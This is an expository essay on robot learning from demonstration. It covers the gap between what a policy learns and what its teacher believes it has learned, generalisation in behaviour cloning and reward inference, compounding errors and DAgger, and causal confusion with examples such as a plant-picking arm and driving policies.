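# What a learning robot has acquired and what its teacher believes it has acquired

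## Learning from demonstration and the teacher's belief about the learner

Learning from demonstration is a method of teaching a robot a new skill by showing it examples of the task instead of writing a program. Calinon (2019) says in *Learning from Demonstration (Programming by Demonstration)* that the aim is to make programming accessible to novices, who already pass skills on to each other in much the same way. The person who gives the examples, called the teacher, may perform the task in front of the robot's cameras, steer the robot by remote control, or move its arm through the motions by hand while its sensors record them. A learning algorithm then turns the recordings into a policy, the rule that maps what the robot senses to what it does.

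The recordings cover a small part of the situations that the robot will meet. In the others, the policy still produces some action, and whether that action is right depends on how the algorithm generalized from the examples. The teacher usually cannot see the policy, so she watches the robot work for a while, forms an opinion of what it can do, and uses that opinion to decide whether to keep teaching the robot or put it to use. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) cites earlier studies in which the success of learning from demonstration depended heavily on how accurately the teacher understood the robot's learning.

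### Clearing a tray of plants

*Quantifying Teaching Behaviour in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Sena and Howard, 2019) uses a task from ornamental horticulture, where firms grow so many varieties that conventional automation is hard to adapt to them. A robot arm with a mechanical hand has to move an unhealthy plant from a tray of 100, arranged in a grid, to a bin beside the tray. To demonstrate, the teacher grips the arm, guides it from a fixed starting point to one plant, presses a button to close the hand, guides the arm to the bin and presses the button again to release the plant.

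A trial is one run of the policy by itself from a given starting situation. It succeeds if the arm hits neither itself nor the table, and the hand closes near enough to the right plant and then opens near enough to the bin. One trial takes about 25 seconds, so watching the robot attempt every plant in the tray would take about 42 minutes. Sena and Howard allowed their teachers 15 minutes for a whole session, which is enough time to watch about 36 attempts if the teacher gives no demonstrations.

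The robot can attempt plants that nobody has demonstrated because Sena and Howard used a task-parameterised Gaussian mixture model, a statistical summary that describes each recorded movement relative to three reference points: the arm's starting position, the target plant and the bin. Where the demonstrations agree closely relative to one of these points, that description gets the most weight. The last part of the reach, for instance, may look much the same relative to the plant, whichever plant it is. Given a new target, the algorithm combines the three descriptions into a new path. The robot may grasp the plant cleanly, but it may also miss, particularly if all the demonstrations came from one end of the tray. This algorithm cannot improve the policy through the robot's own practice, so the quality of the result depends on which plants the teacher chose to demonstrate.

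### From demonstrations to belief

The first half of Sena and Howard's model uses definitions from *A Formalism for Learning from Demonstration* (Billing and Hellström, 2010). The basic unit in both works is the event history, a record of one run with its starting conditions, everything the robot sensed and every action it took. The task set, B, contains every possible event history in which the robot does the task the way the teacher wants. For the tray, B contains the acceptable ways of picking and binning a plant from any of the 100 positions. The robot has access only to the demonstrations, b, which are normally a tiny fraction of B.

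A learning function turns b into a policy. In Sena and Howard's version, it does this again after each new demonstration, using all the demonstrations so far. The policy implies the learned behaviour, R, which is every event history the policy could produce across all situations. Billing and Hellström point out that R depends on the surroundings as much as on the policy, so the same policy has a different R if the tray is deeper or the bin is on the other side.

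Of R the teacher sees only the observed behaviour, r, the trials she has watched. Here Sena and Howard go beyond the older formalism, which has no place for what the teacher thinks. They add a believed behaviour, R̃, the teacher's estimate of R, and write it as a function of two things:

R̃ = ω(r, Q)

Q stands for whatever the teacher brought with her, such as experience with human trainees, assumptions about machines, or general optimism. The function ω is how she interprets what she sees. If she has watched no trials, r is empty and R̃ comes from Q and her memory of what she demonstrated. If she has watched the robot repeat only the plants she had just shown it, r matches b, but she still has no evidence about the other positions.

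Her belief then helps determine what she shows next. Sena and Howard write the enlarged set of demonstrations as a function of R̃, her own idea of the task (B̃, which may be narrower or vaguer than B), the demonstrations so far, and again Q. A teacher with a wrong estimate of R picks the wrong plant to demonstrate or stops too soon, and her mistake affects the data the robot learns from.

In *Using perspective taking to learn from ambiguous demonstrations* (2006), Breazeal, Berlin and colleagues observed that an untrained person's demonstrations can make sense to another person and still be incomplete or ambiguous as training data. They expected the teacher to read the learner's state from its expressions and attempts, and to adjust. Their robot, Leonardo, kept a separate record of what the teacher could see of the objects on the table, so that it could interpret a demonstration from her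 viewpoint. *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners* (2025) presents a later model in which the robot estimates R̃. In its example, a person teaching a card-sorting rule is mistaken about whether the robot has learned the rule yet. The robot estimates that mistaken belief and chooses expressions of confidence to correct it.

R̃ deliberately covers only what the robot would do. Ramaraj (2021), in *Robots that Help Humans Build Better Mental Models of Robots*, defines the teacher's mental model more broadly, to include the robot's knowledge, capabilities, shortcomings, goals and intentions. A teacher who correctly predicts that the arm will swing wide of the tray can be wrong about why it does so without making R̃ less accurate.

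Sena and Howard's loop does not include the timing of the robot's learning. Dallas, Dallas and Louie (2026), in *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics*, sort teaching systems by how often the robot's model changes: never, once after the session, at milestones during it, or continuously. Teachers can rarely see this schedule, so Dallas and colleagues treat learning, from the teacher's view, as starting at the first visible change in behaviour. A robot that updates continuously may show nothing until the change is large enough to notice. Another may respond visibly to each correction and store none of it. In both cases the teacher can judge every trial correctly and still be wrong about the robot's current state, because she is wrong about when it learns.

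### Measuring the teaching and the gap

Sena and Howard define generalisation as the existence of successful behaviour that the teacher did not demonstrate. In symbols, (R \ b) ∩ B is not empty, which means that removing the demonstrations from the learned behaviour leaves something that belongs to the task. The definition requires success on only one undemonstrated plant, and it doesn't count failures as generalisation. In a wider sense of the word, a policy generalises whenever it acts outside its demonstrations, so the hand that closes on air is an example of generalising badly.

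The amount learned has its own measure, teaching efficacy, which is the share of the task set that the learned behaviour covers:

ε = |R ∩ B| / |B|

Teaching efficiency divides that share by the number of demonstrations:

η = ε / |b|

Computing either figure requires sets whose members can be counted, but the possible paths of an arm form a continuum. Sena and Howard therefore replaced B with the 100 tray positions, had the model generate a path for each one, and checked the paths against the criteria for success. The result approximates R without depending on the teacher's opinion, so it can serve as a standard for judging that opinion.

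The gap between what the robot has learned and what the teacher believes it has learned is the mismatch between R and R̃. The teacher overestimates the robot at positions where she expects it to succeed but it would fail, and underestimates it where she expects it to fail but it would succeed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 5 demonstrations the robot has mastered 60 of the 100 positions. The teacher believes it has mastered 90, and she is right about 55 of those.

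| | Teacher believes mastered | Teacher believes not mastered | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 55 | 5 | 60 |
| Not mastered | 35 | 5 | 40 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Efficacy is 0.60 and efficiency is 0.12. The teacher overestimates the robot at 35 positions and underestimates it at 5, so she is wrong about 40. Comparing only the totals, 90 positions believed mastered and 60 actually mastered, would put her error at 30, because the 5 underestimates cancel 5 of the overestimates. She also can't tell from the totals where the errors are, which she would need to know to choose the next plant.

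If she stops teaching and sets the robot to clear a full tray, she expects 10 failures and gets 40. If she continues, she will naturally demonstrate one of the 10 plants she thinks the robot can't pick yet, although it can already pick half of them. She has no reason to demonstrate at the 35 positions that most need it, because she thinks the robot has already learned them.

Efficiency has to be considered together with efficacy. If a teacher stops after a single demonstration and the robot has mastered 20 positions, the teacher's efficiency is 0.20, well above the 0.12 in the example, but the robot fails at four plants in five.

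Sena and Howard connect each direction of the gap with a familiar teaching failure. Undemonstrated states are parts of the task that the robot still cannot do once the teacher has given every demonstration she thinks it needs; they attribute these to overestimation. Ambiguous demonstrations are so similar to earlier ones that efficacy hardly moves, and these they attribute to underestimation, since the teacher did not realise how much her previous examples had already achieved. (Plainly incorrect demonstrations, such as picking a different plant from the one she had announced, come from a slip of hand or memory and need no false belief.)

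The connection is plausible but loose. In the example, the robot fails at 40 positions and the teacher knows about 5 of them, but a count of undemonstrated states would not separate those 5 from the other 35. Sena and Howard concede that some of their teachers may have left plants uncovered because the 15 minutes ran out. They also inferred the teachers' beliefs from their teaching, without asking them to mark the positions they thought the robot had mastered. Efficacy and efficiency therefore measure teaching directly, but finding the size of the gap also requires measuring R̃.

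### Behaviour outside the task

A policy taught on the plants at the edge of the tray will probably also pick up a plant just beyond it, although nobody asked for this. The two formalisms differ on whether this should count against the robot.

Billing and Hellström describe good generalisation as minimising both B \ R, the parts of the task that the robot cannot do, and R \ B, the things it would do that are not part of the task, so the ideal policy does the whole task and nothing else. Sena and Howard drop R \ B because both sets are usually too large for anyone to observe in full, and because an exact match is more than the task requires. In their example of the plant beyond the edge, the robot's ability to pick that plant neither interferes with clearing the tray nor takes the teacher any extra effort, so efficacy does not count it.

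The disagreement is smaller than it looks. Elsewhere in the same paper, Billing and Hellström say they are satisfied with a policy that stays within the desired behaviour when it starts within it, so they require nothing of the policy in foreign situations. R \ B also includes behaviour in familiar situations that the policy produces and B excludes, such as striking the table on the way to a plant in the middle of the tray. Sena and Howard's measure counts such a trial as one position not mastered, but gives the collision the same weight as a grasp that misses by a centimetre.

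Leaving out strictly foreign situations is safe if they never reach the policy, or if nothing the robot does in them can cause harm. Sena and Howard's tray setup met the first condition by design. The teacher pointed to a plant, an experimenter entered it as the target, and printed markers gave the robot the location of the tray and bin, so the policy never had to determine whether there was anything to pick. If a second tray of healthy seedlings were placed next to the first and the robot chose its own targets, the same surplus skill would send good plants to the bin.

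Newer robots often lack that protection. Many now run on vision-language-action models, large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into movements. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six such policies in a simulated kitchen with ten possible tasks. Given a proper instruction, the policies completed the right task in 75.5 to 96.0 per cent of trials. When the instruction was left empty, all six started moving in every trial, and five went on to complete some task in 30.5 to 94.0 per cent of trials. Jang and colleagues trace this to the training data, in which every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with the task done, so the policies are never shown an example of holding still. The usual success rate, like efficacy, covers only requested tasks and therefore does not reveal the problem. The tests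 were in simulation, but a person beside a real arm would have reason to expect it to wait for an instruction.

A missing object can have the same effect as a missing instruction. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a test of similar models, experimenters removed a bottle of salad dressing that a policy had been trained to pick up. The policy still reached for the bottle's usual place and closed the gripper there.

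One could repair Sena and Howard's measure by defining B more broadly, without going back to Billing and Hellström's. If the teacher wants the arm to stay still when the tray is empty, then staying still is part of the task, and the efficacy measure should include it. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) supplies candidates for this broader B by listing the kinds of request that a robot should decline, including requests for an absent object, for one of several objects that fit the description equally well, for something physically impossible, and for a state that already holds.

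The difficulty is that someone has to think of these cases. Sena and Howard name the problem of identifying the task the user really has in mind as a limitation of their framework. Inaction is an easy part of this problem to overlook, because few people would think to demonstrate a robot doing nothing. A grower who assumes the arm will rest over an empty tray still has a belief about R, but checking all 100 planted positions would not test it.

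## How a learned policy acts in situations nobody demonstrated

A policy is a mathematical function with an output for every possible reading of the robot's sensors, so it always produces some action. The output may be one action or a set of probabilities over actions. Standing still is also an action that the function has to produce.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes a simple policy that steers a kart in the racing game Super Tux Kart after training on a person's driving. The program shrinks each image of the game to 25 by 19 pixels, multiplies every colour value by a learned weight, and adds up the results to get a joystick position. It would also return a joystick position for a photograph of a seed tray, because it can compute this sum for any image.

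### What the training objective scores

Behaviour cloning fits a policy to reproduce the demonstrated action in each demonstrated situation. Suppose a teacher gives n demonstrations of T steps each, and write xᵢₜ for what the robot sensed at step t of demonstration i, and aᵢₜ for what the teacher did there. In the simplest version, as Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, set it out, the algorithm searches the set Π of policies it can represent for the one with the lowest value of

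L(π) = Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ 1[π(xᵢₜ) ≠ aᵢₜ]

The bracket is 1 if the policy's action differs from the teacher's and 0 if it matches. Many systems instead use the logarithmic loss, Σᵢ Σₜ log(1/π(aᵢₜ | xᵢₜ)), which rises as the policy gives less probability to the teacher's action. For a robot arm, whose actions are quantities such as joint angles, another common choice is the squared distance between the policy's action and the teacher's.

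All of these evaluate the policy only at the points xᵢₜ. Suppose two policies perfectly reproduce the demonstrations for five plant positions. With the plant at a sixth position, one policy grasps it and the other drives the hand into the table. Both have zero loss, so the demonstrations provide no basis for choosing the better one. The outcome depends on which functions the designers included in Π and which of the equally well-fitting functions their fitting procedure reaches.

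In the kart program, part of this built-in preference is a single term that Ross and colleagues added, a small penalty on large weights. If two controllers fit the recorded laps about equally well, the procedure returns the one with the smaller weights. The penalty has nothing to do with driving, but it helps determine how the kart steers on a stretch of track that nobody drove.

### Between and beyond the demonstrations

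The mixture model from the plant tray makes more useful assumptions. Sena and Howard also used it on a flat maze, where the teacher guided a light robot arm from anywhere in a start zone 20 cm wide, past two obstacles, to a small goal. Each recorded sample pairs a time with the position of the hand. The reference points, or frames, are now the start, the goal and each obstacle, and the algorithm fits 11 Gaussians in each frame. Each Gaussian is a bell-shaped distribution that gives the average position and spread for one phase of the movement. For a new start, the algorithm shifts the Gaussians along with their frames and multiplies them together.

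Multiplying two Gaussians with averages μ₁ and μ₂ and spreads σ₁ and σ₂ gives a third, whose average is

μ = (μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

Dividing by the squared spread gives closer agreement more weight. A simple example with invented numbers uses only the start and goal frames and one direction of movement. Early in the movement, the start frame puts the hand 12 cm from the left wall with a spread of 1 cm, because the demonstrations all set off in much the same way. The goal frame puts it at 4 cm with a spread of 3 cm. The result is 11.2 cm. Late in the movement, the two frames give the same positions but the spreads are swapped, so the result is 4.8 cm. The arm leaves the new start much as it left the old ones and arrives at the goal as it did before, although no teacher recorded this path. In one sequence that Sena and Howard illustrate, five demonstrations were enough for the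 model to succeed from all 140 starting points in their test grid.

The same arithmetic goes wrong if the demonstrations didn't vary. If a teacher always begins from one spot, the start never moves relative to the goal, so her recordings look equally consistent in both frames. If both spreads are 1 cm, the model places the hand at 8 cm at both moments, halfway between the two descriptions, where there may be an obstacle. The spread of the product doesn't show that the frames disagree, because it depends only on σ₁ and σ₂ and is 0.7 cm whether the frames agree exactly or differ by 8 cm.

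### Acting on an inferred reward

Reward inference assumes that the teacher's actions serve a preference, estimates the preference, and then computes actions that satisfy it. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, apply it to a robot that learns to sort objects into bins. The robot scores each placement by a weighted sum of features, such as whether the object matches the bin in colour or shape and how near the bin is. It doesn't know the weights, θ, and estimates them from the formula

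p(a | s, θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, a))

Here Q is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, from taking action a in situation s and acting as well as possible afterwards, if θ are the true weights. Sena and Howard use the same letter for something unrelated, the teacher's prior assumptions. β measures how reliably the teacher picks good actions. She picks at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best action when β is large. After each demonstration, the robot multiplies its belief in every candidate θ by the probability of the teacher's action under that θ, then rescales the results to add up to one.

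Suppose there are three bins and the robot considers two rules, sort by colour and sort by shape, equally likely. The teacher puts a red cube in the bin that matches its colour, although another bin matches its shape. If a match is worth 1, a mismatch 0, and β is 2, this action has a probability of 0.79 under the colour rule and 0.11 under the shape rule. The robot's belief in the colour rule rises from 50 to 88 per cent, and a second demonstration of the same kind raises it to 98 per cent.

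The robot can now sort a blue cone it has never seen. If someone rearranges the bins, it computes new placements from the same rule, but a cloned policy may keep aiming for the old locations, as the policy in the LIBERO-PRO test kept reaching for a missing bottle. Huang and colleagues say that an inferred reward typically generalises better across tasks than a direct mapping from situations to actions, but they take this premise from earlier work and did not test it.

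A wrong reward generalises just as readily as a correct one, and the robot can only infer rewards from the features its designers gave it. In some of Huang and colleagues' simulations, with 3 bins and 50 objects, the robot lacked a feature that the correct rule depended on. No number of demonstrations could have taught it the task, but it still had a best guess for every object. When the simulated teachers got no feedback during the lesson, they substantially overestimated how well the robot was doing.

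### Joining parts of different demonstrations

People seldom do a task the same way every time. If a teacher carries half her plants to the left of a tall pot and half to the right, a policy that minimises squared error will learn the average of the two routes, which runs through the pot. In *π0.7*, a description of a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, Ai, Amin and colleagues warn that a model trained on data with mixed strategies can average them in this way.

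Generative policies can represent both routes. A diffusion policy, or one trained by the related method of flow matching, starts with random numbers and corrects them in several rounds until they form a plausible sequence of actions. Depending on the starting numbers, the robot's route goes to the left or to the right. The π0.7 model uses five rounds to generate a sequence of 50 actions, executes 15 or 25 of them, and then generates a new sequence from the latest camera images. Most of the robots it controls take 50 actions a second, so it generates a new sequence two or three times a second.

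The training objective doesn't require consecutive plans to come from the same demonstration. Where two demonstrations pass through similar situations, the policy can start out following one and then switch to the other. It might reach for a plant the way the teacher did on Monday and bin it the way she did on Tuesday, which would be useful if no single recording covered that combination. But if she lifted tall plants high over the rim of the tray and slid short ones out low, the policy might grasp a tall plant correctly and then slide it out low, into the rim. Giving the policy some memory makes such a switch less likely, and π0.7 can take in several earlier camera images, taken one second apart, for this sort of purpose.

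Because the starting numbers are random, the robot may also act differently in two trials from the same position. A teacher who has watched it pass the pot on the left has seen only one of the things it might do from that position.

Ai and colleagues report recombination on a larger scale, with π0.7 combining whole skills to do tasks absent from its training. They credit this mainly to varied training data with detailed prompts, so the result isn't evidence that a generative policy trained on one teacher's recordings would do the same.

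### Behaviour from data the teacher never saw

The plant-picking robot learned only from its teacher's demonstrations, but a pretrained model has many other sources of behaviour. The π0.7 model starts from a network with 4 billion parameters that another company had already trained on images and text. Its developers then trained it on demonstrations from many kinds of robot, first-person video of people doing tasks, web data such as questions about pictures, and recordings of earlier models at work, including their failures. A teacher who trains such a model further adds her demonstrations to a very large collection. In situations that fall between her examples, the robot may act on data recorded in another person's kitchen or on another robot, in which case remembering what she demonstrated will not help her predict what it does.

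Ai and colleagues deliberately include failures in the training data to show the model more of the situations that can arise in a task, and they use labels to keep the failures from spoiling its behaviour. In training, a prompt can state how long a recording took, how good it was on a scale from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake at that moment. In use, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. On four tasks that included folding laundry and making espresso, a version trained without the labels did worse, mostly because it completed fewer tasks per hour. The policy has learned both good and bad ways of doing the task, and the prompt steers it towards the good ones. The developers omit all the labels from 15 per cent of training examples so that the model can also run without them.

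With so much data, it is hard to tell which situations nobody demonstrated. Ai and colleagues say the breadth of their training set makes it difficult to quantify how new a test instruction is, so they wrote deliberately odd ones that were more likely to be new, such as a request for an object one would use to eat soup. A teacher who has never seen the training set has much less information for judging whether an instruction is new.

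### How small errors lead to unfamiliar situations

Unfamiliar situations can arise from changes in the robot's surroundings, such as a new plant or a moved bin, but the policy can also cause them itself. If it moves the hand slightly further left than the teacher would have, the next camera image differs a little from any she recorded, and the policy is more likely to compute a wrong action from it. The mixture model largely avoids this problem because it computes a whole path as a function of time before the arm moves, whereas most current policies compute their actions from recent sensor readings as they go.

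If a policy has a 1 per cent chance of error at each step in familiar situations, its chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent. At 50 steps a second, those 100 steps take two seconds. How much this matters depends on what happens after an error. A better policy, with an error rate of 0.1 per cent, averages 0.1 wrong steps in a run of 100 and 0.2 in a run of 200 if it recovers immediately each time. If it never recovers from its first error, so that every later step is also wrong, the averages are 4.9 and 18.8, which means that doubling the length of the task nearly quadruples the number of wrong steps.

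Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the guarantee for ordinary behaviour cloning worsens in this way, with the square of the task's length. Writing δ for the error rate, the bound is

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²δ

J is the total cost of a run of T steps, each of which costs between 0 and 1, and π\* is the teacher's own policy. The error rate δ is an average over the situations that occur in the teacher's runs. Roughly, the first error can come at any of T steps, with a probability of about δ at each, and it can spoil up to T steps. For an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the bound allows an extra cost of 100, which is the most that any run of that length can cost, so the bound guarantees nothing in this case. The bound is a worst case that some problems reach, but the extra cost may be far lower in a task where small errors correct themselves.

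Ross and colleagues found the effect in two games. In the kart-racing game, the track floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. More laps by the human driver didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few examples of getting back to the middle from the edge. In Super Mario Bros., the demonstrations came from a planning program with access to the game's internal state, which always jumped well before an obstacle. The learned policy sometimes jumped too late and ended up pressed against the obstacle. It often stayed there, because the planner had never been in that position and so had never shown how to get out. In both games, the demonstrator's skill was part of the problem, because it kept the demonstrations away from situations that a less skilled policy would get into.

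Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The algorithm first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations. It then runs the policy and records the situations it gets into, and the teacher says what she would have done in each. The algorithm adds her answers to the data, trains a new policy on all the data, and repeats. In early rounds the teacher can take some of the actions herself, so that a poor policy doesn't fill the data with situations a better one would never reach. At the end, the algorithm keeps the policy that does best in validation.

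Training on the policy's own situations changes the guarantee to

J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + uTδ + a constant

The error rate δ now refers to the situations that the policies reach during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. If she can recover within a few steps, u is small and the cost grows in proportion to T. With u = 3, an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the term uTδ is 3, compared with 100 in the earlier bound. If the action cannot be undone, such as dropping a plant off the bench, u may be as large as T, and the new bound is then no better than the earlier one.

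In the racing game, the policy trained with DAgger stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of about one lap each. An older method by Ross and Bagnell, which mixed policies at random, still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., stages averaged about 4,250 units long, and the best version of DAgger covered 3,030 units before Mario died or ran out of time. The benefit was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program read words letter by letter and used its previous guess to help identify the next letter. Ordinary training got 83.6 per cent of letters correct and DAgger 85.5 per cent. A wrong guess in this test changes only a small part of the next input, unlike a steering error, which changes the whole image.

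DAgger is demanding for the teacher, who has to say at every step what she would do in a situation the policy reached, without feeling the effect of her own corrections. Such answers are easier to collect from a planning program than from a grower standing beside a robot arm. The teacher may also learn where the policy goes wrong, which an ordinary demonstration would not show her. However, the rounds cover only the starting situations from which the policy runs. If every run begins with a plant at the front of the tray, neither the policy nor the teacher learns anything new about the back.

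### The dispute over how fast errors grow

For more than a decade, the quadratic growth of error was the standard argument for methods like DAgger. Foster and colleagues showed that part of this growth came from the choice of loss. The older analysis starts from a given error rate per step and bounds its effect. They studied how low the error, measured over whole runs, can get with n demonstrations.

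Their argument compares the teacher's run with the policy's run from the same start. Until the first step at which the two choose different actions, the runs are the same. The chance that they ever differ is therefore equal whether one follows the teacher's run or the policy's, and there is no penalty for moving from familiar situations to unfamiliar ones. A difference can cost at most T. Minimising the logarithmic loss amounts to estimating the probabilities of whole runs, and the error of that estimate depends on the number of demonstrations and the size of Π, but not directly on T. The gap between teacher and policy is then roughly

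T · log|Π| / n, where the older analysis gave T² · log|Π| / n

Suppose a set of demonstrations reduces the chance that the robot ever departs from the teacher's run to 10 per cent. The expected loss is then at most 10 on a task of 100 steps and at most 20 on a task of 200. To keep the chance at 10 per cent, the error rate per step must fall as the task gets longer, which it can do because a longer demonstration contains more examples of the same rule.

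The result has three conditions. First, the policy has to apply one rule at every step, or at least share most of its parameters between steps, which nearly all practical systems do. If each step has separate parameters, the quadratic growth returns. Second, the set Π has to contain the teacher's policy. Third, the teacher has to be deterministic, always doing the same thing in the same situation. If she varies, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the task's length, unless her variations make little difference to the outcome. The grower who passes the pot sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right doesn't meet this third condition, but she may lose little by it if both routes work equally well.

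Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with demonstrations from policies trained by reinforcement learning. When they adjusted the scores for the length of the task, longer tasks were no harder to imitate. They also proved that, under their assumptions, no method of asking the teacher further questions can do better than behaviour cloning in general. They still expect that behaviour cloning is unstable in practice and that asking further questions, as DAgger does, helps, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain either effect.

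Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, object that the argument relies on the policy's actions matching the teacher's exactly. A policy can do this when the actions are game buttons or words, but when they are continuous it will differ from the teacher practically everywhere, for example by turning a joint to 31.3 degrees instead of 31.4. In a simple version of the problem, they show that the distance between a learner's answers and the right ones can shrink in proportion to 1/n while the chance of not matching exactly stays at 100 per cent. A bound based on exact matches then gives no useful guarantee. Rounding the actions to a grid would restore the matches, but the rounding errors can themselves compound.

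Their main theorem concerns systems that look safe because the effect of a nudge dies away exponentially, both when the system runs by itself and when the teacher controls it. The teacher's policy is also smooth and deterministic. A learned policy counts as "simple" here if it varies smoothly, reacts only to the present situation, and has the same amount of randomness everywhere. They construct problems of this kind in which any simple policy can have an error in use that is about 1.05ᵀ times its error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling, where T is the number of steps. The factor is 131 for 100 steps and about 17,000 for 200.

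The proof uses two worlds in which the demonstrations look the same. In each, the teacher's corrections keep the system steady, but the corrections that work in one world make the other unstable. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not imitate the teacher. Any simple policy that stays close to the demonstrations therefore risks amplifying its own small errors in one of the two worlds. Since the proof depends only on the form of the final policy, it also applies to reward inference, unless the robot can practise in its surroundings after the demonstrations. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated such a system, a policy trained on squared error drifted badly. A diffusion policy did better, and better still if it committed to four or eight actions at a time. Sending no commands gave larger errors at first, but they did not build up, and by the end they were smaller than those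 of every learned policy.

The two results are compatible because Simchowitz and colleagues prove only that bad cases exist among systems that seem harmless, and the walking robot, which also has continuous actions, was evidently not one of them. Neither paper shows how common the bad cases are among real robot arms and tasks. Simchowitz and colleagues offer a reason why current systems work despite the theorem. Engineers adopted diffusion policies and the practice of executing several actions per plan mostly to cope with teachers who vary, but both also fall outside the theorem's definition of a simple policy. However, they prove that if the system is unstable without the teacher's control, no method that learns from demonstrations alone can avoid exponential growth in error in the worst case.

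Their most practical result is that plain behaviour cloning works, with only limited compounding of errors, if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the intended path and the teacher's corrections keep the system stable. A teacher who starts some demonstrations with the arm off course, and lets the robot record how she brings it back, may therefore do more for the policy than one who repeats the same clean movement.

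## When the demonstrations fit more than one rule

A teacher wants a robot to take a red cup rather than the blue one beside it. In all her demonstrations the red cup is on the left, so "take the red cup" and "take the left cup" call for the same movement. If the robot learns the second rule, it will match every demonstration and succeed in every trial she watches until someone puts the red cup on the right.

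Researchers call such a problem underspecified, meaning that several rules fit the training data but differ in other situations. Suppose four yes/no features describe everything the robot senses: whether the red cup is on the left, whether it is full, whether the lamp is on, and whether there is a spoon on the table. These make 2⁴ = 16 situations, and in each the robot can take the left or the right cup. If the teacher demonstrates 10 of them, the action in the other 6 is left open, so 2⁶ = 64 policies fit everything she did, and behaviour cloning gives each of them a loss of zero. One of the 64 does what she wants in all six open situations, and 20 get exactly three of the six wrong.

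Each new situation she demonstrates halves the number of policies that fit, while repeating an old one leaves that number unchanged. If she never moves the red cup from the left, she can show at most 8 of the 16 situations, so at least 2⁸ = 256 policies will still fit, however many demonstrations she gives.

Reward inference has the same difficulty. If a demonstration is equally probable under two candidate rewards, the robot multiplies its belief in each by the same number, so the ratio between the two beliefs doesn't change. A robot that starts out undecided between colour and position will still be undecided after a thousand such demonstrations with cups.

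The count shows only how many policies fit the demonstrations. Learning algorithms don't pick among the 64 policies at random, and a camera image has far more than four features, so finding out which rules robots learn requires experiments.

### Cues that accompany the teacher's action

Causal confusion is the error of learning to act on something that accompanies the teacher's action but isn't her reason for it. In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine illustrate it with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the light is on. The other sees the same image with the dashboard masked and learns to brake for pedestrians.

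The wrong rule, "brake when the light is on," fits the recordings almost perfectly. If the driver brakes for three seconds and the camera takes ten pictures a second, the light is already on in 29 of the 30 pictures, so the rule is wrong only in the first. But a car that follows this rule on the road never starts to brake, because the light stays off until the car brakes. Nobody has to rearrange anything to expose the error, since the policy's own actions lead it into the situation where it fails, as with compounding errors.

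To test the effect, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the policy's inputs in several simulated tasks, including a hopping robot and three Atari games. In the Atari games, they drew the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen. Policies with this input either needed many more demonstrations to reach the same score or never reached it. In Pong, they predicted the expert's actions better than policies without it on demonstrations not used for training, but played worse.

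The same pattern appears in driving results that de Haan and colleagues take from earlier work in a realistic video game. A network that could see the car's recent path predicted the driver's actions better than one that couldn't. When the two networks drove, the one that saw the path covered little more than half the distance the other did and averaged 6.5 collisions, compared with 3.4, although the collision counts varied widely. Researchers usually test a cloned policy on demonstrations held back from training. Here the worse policy scores better on that test because the held-back demonstrations contain the same misleading cue.

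*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes copying the previous action as a widespread form of the problem. People move smoothly, so repeating the last action is right at most steps of most demonstrations. Learned rewards can go wrong in a similar way. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a program learned a reward from people's preferences between pairs of movements. Even after many comparisons, the program failed to distinguish causes from things that were only correlated with them.

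As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues proposed training one network that can run with any subset of its inputs switched off, then finding the subset that works. To find it, the program either queries the expert about situations where the network's actions vary most between subsets, or runs the network with different subsets and compares the scores. With n inputs there are 2ⁿ subsets, which is manageable for a short list of measurements but far too many for a camera image.

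The problem was still open in 2025. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) presents a method that learns which of the 153,600 numbers (512 × 15 × 20) in the encoded image matter. A policy trained this way did better than the same kind of policy without this step, and better than one trained on randomly varied scenes. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a teacher showing a robot how to make coffee with a cup that always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works until someone moves the bowl.

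### Preferences the robot cannot represent

In these examples, the teacher's rule was one the robot could have learned. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where it is not. A robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table and infers what a person cares about as a set of weights on three features: the efficiency of the movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. A person who wants the arm to keep the cup away from her body cannot teach it this, because no combination of the three weights expresses that preference.

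In Huang and colleagues' simulations, the sorting robot that lacked a feature kept making its best guess. Bobu and colleagues give their arm a way to detect the problem by having it estimate β, the number that measures how reliably the teacher picks good actions, from the demonstrations along with the other unknowns.

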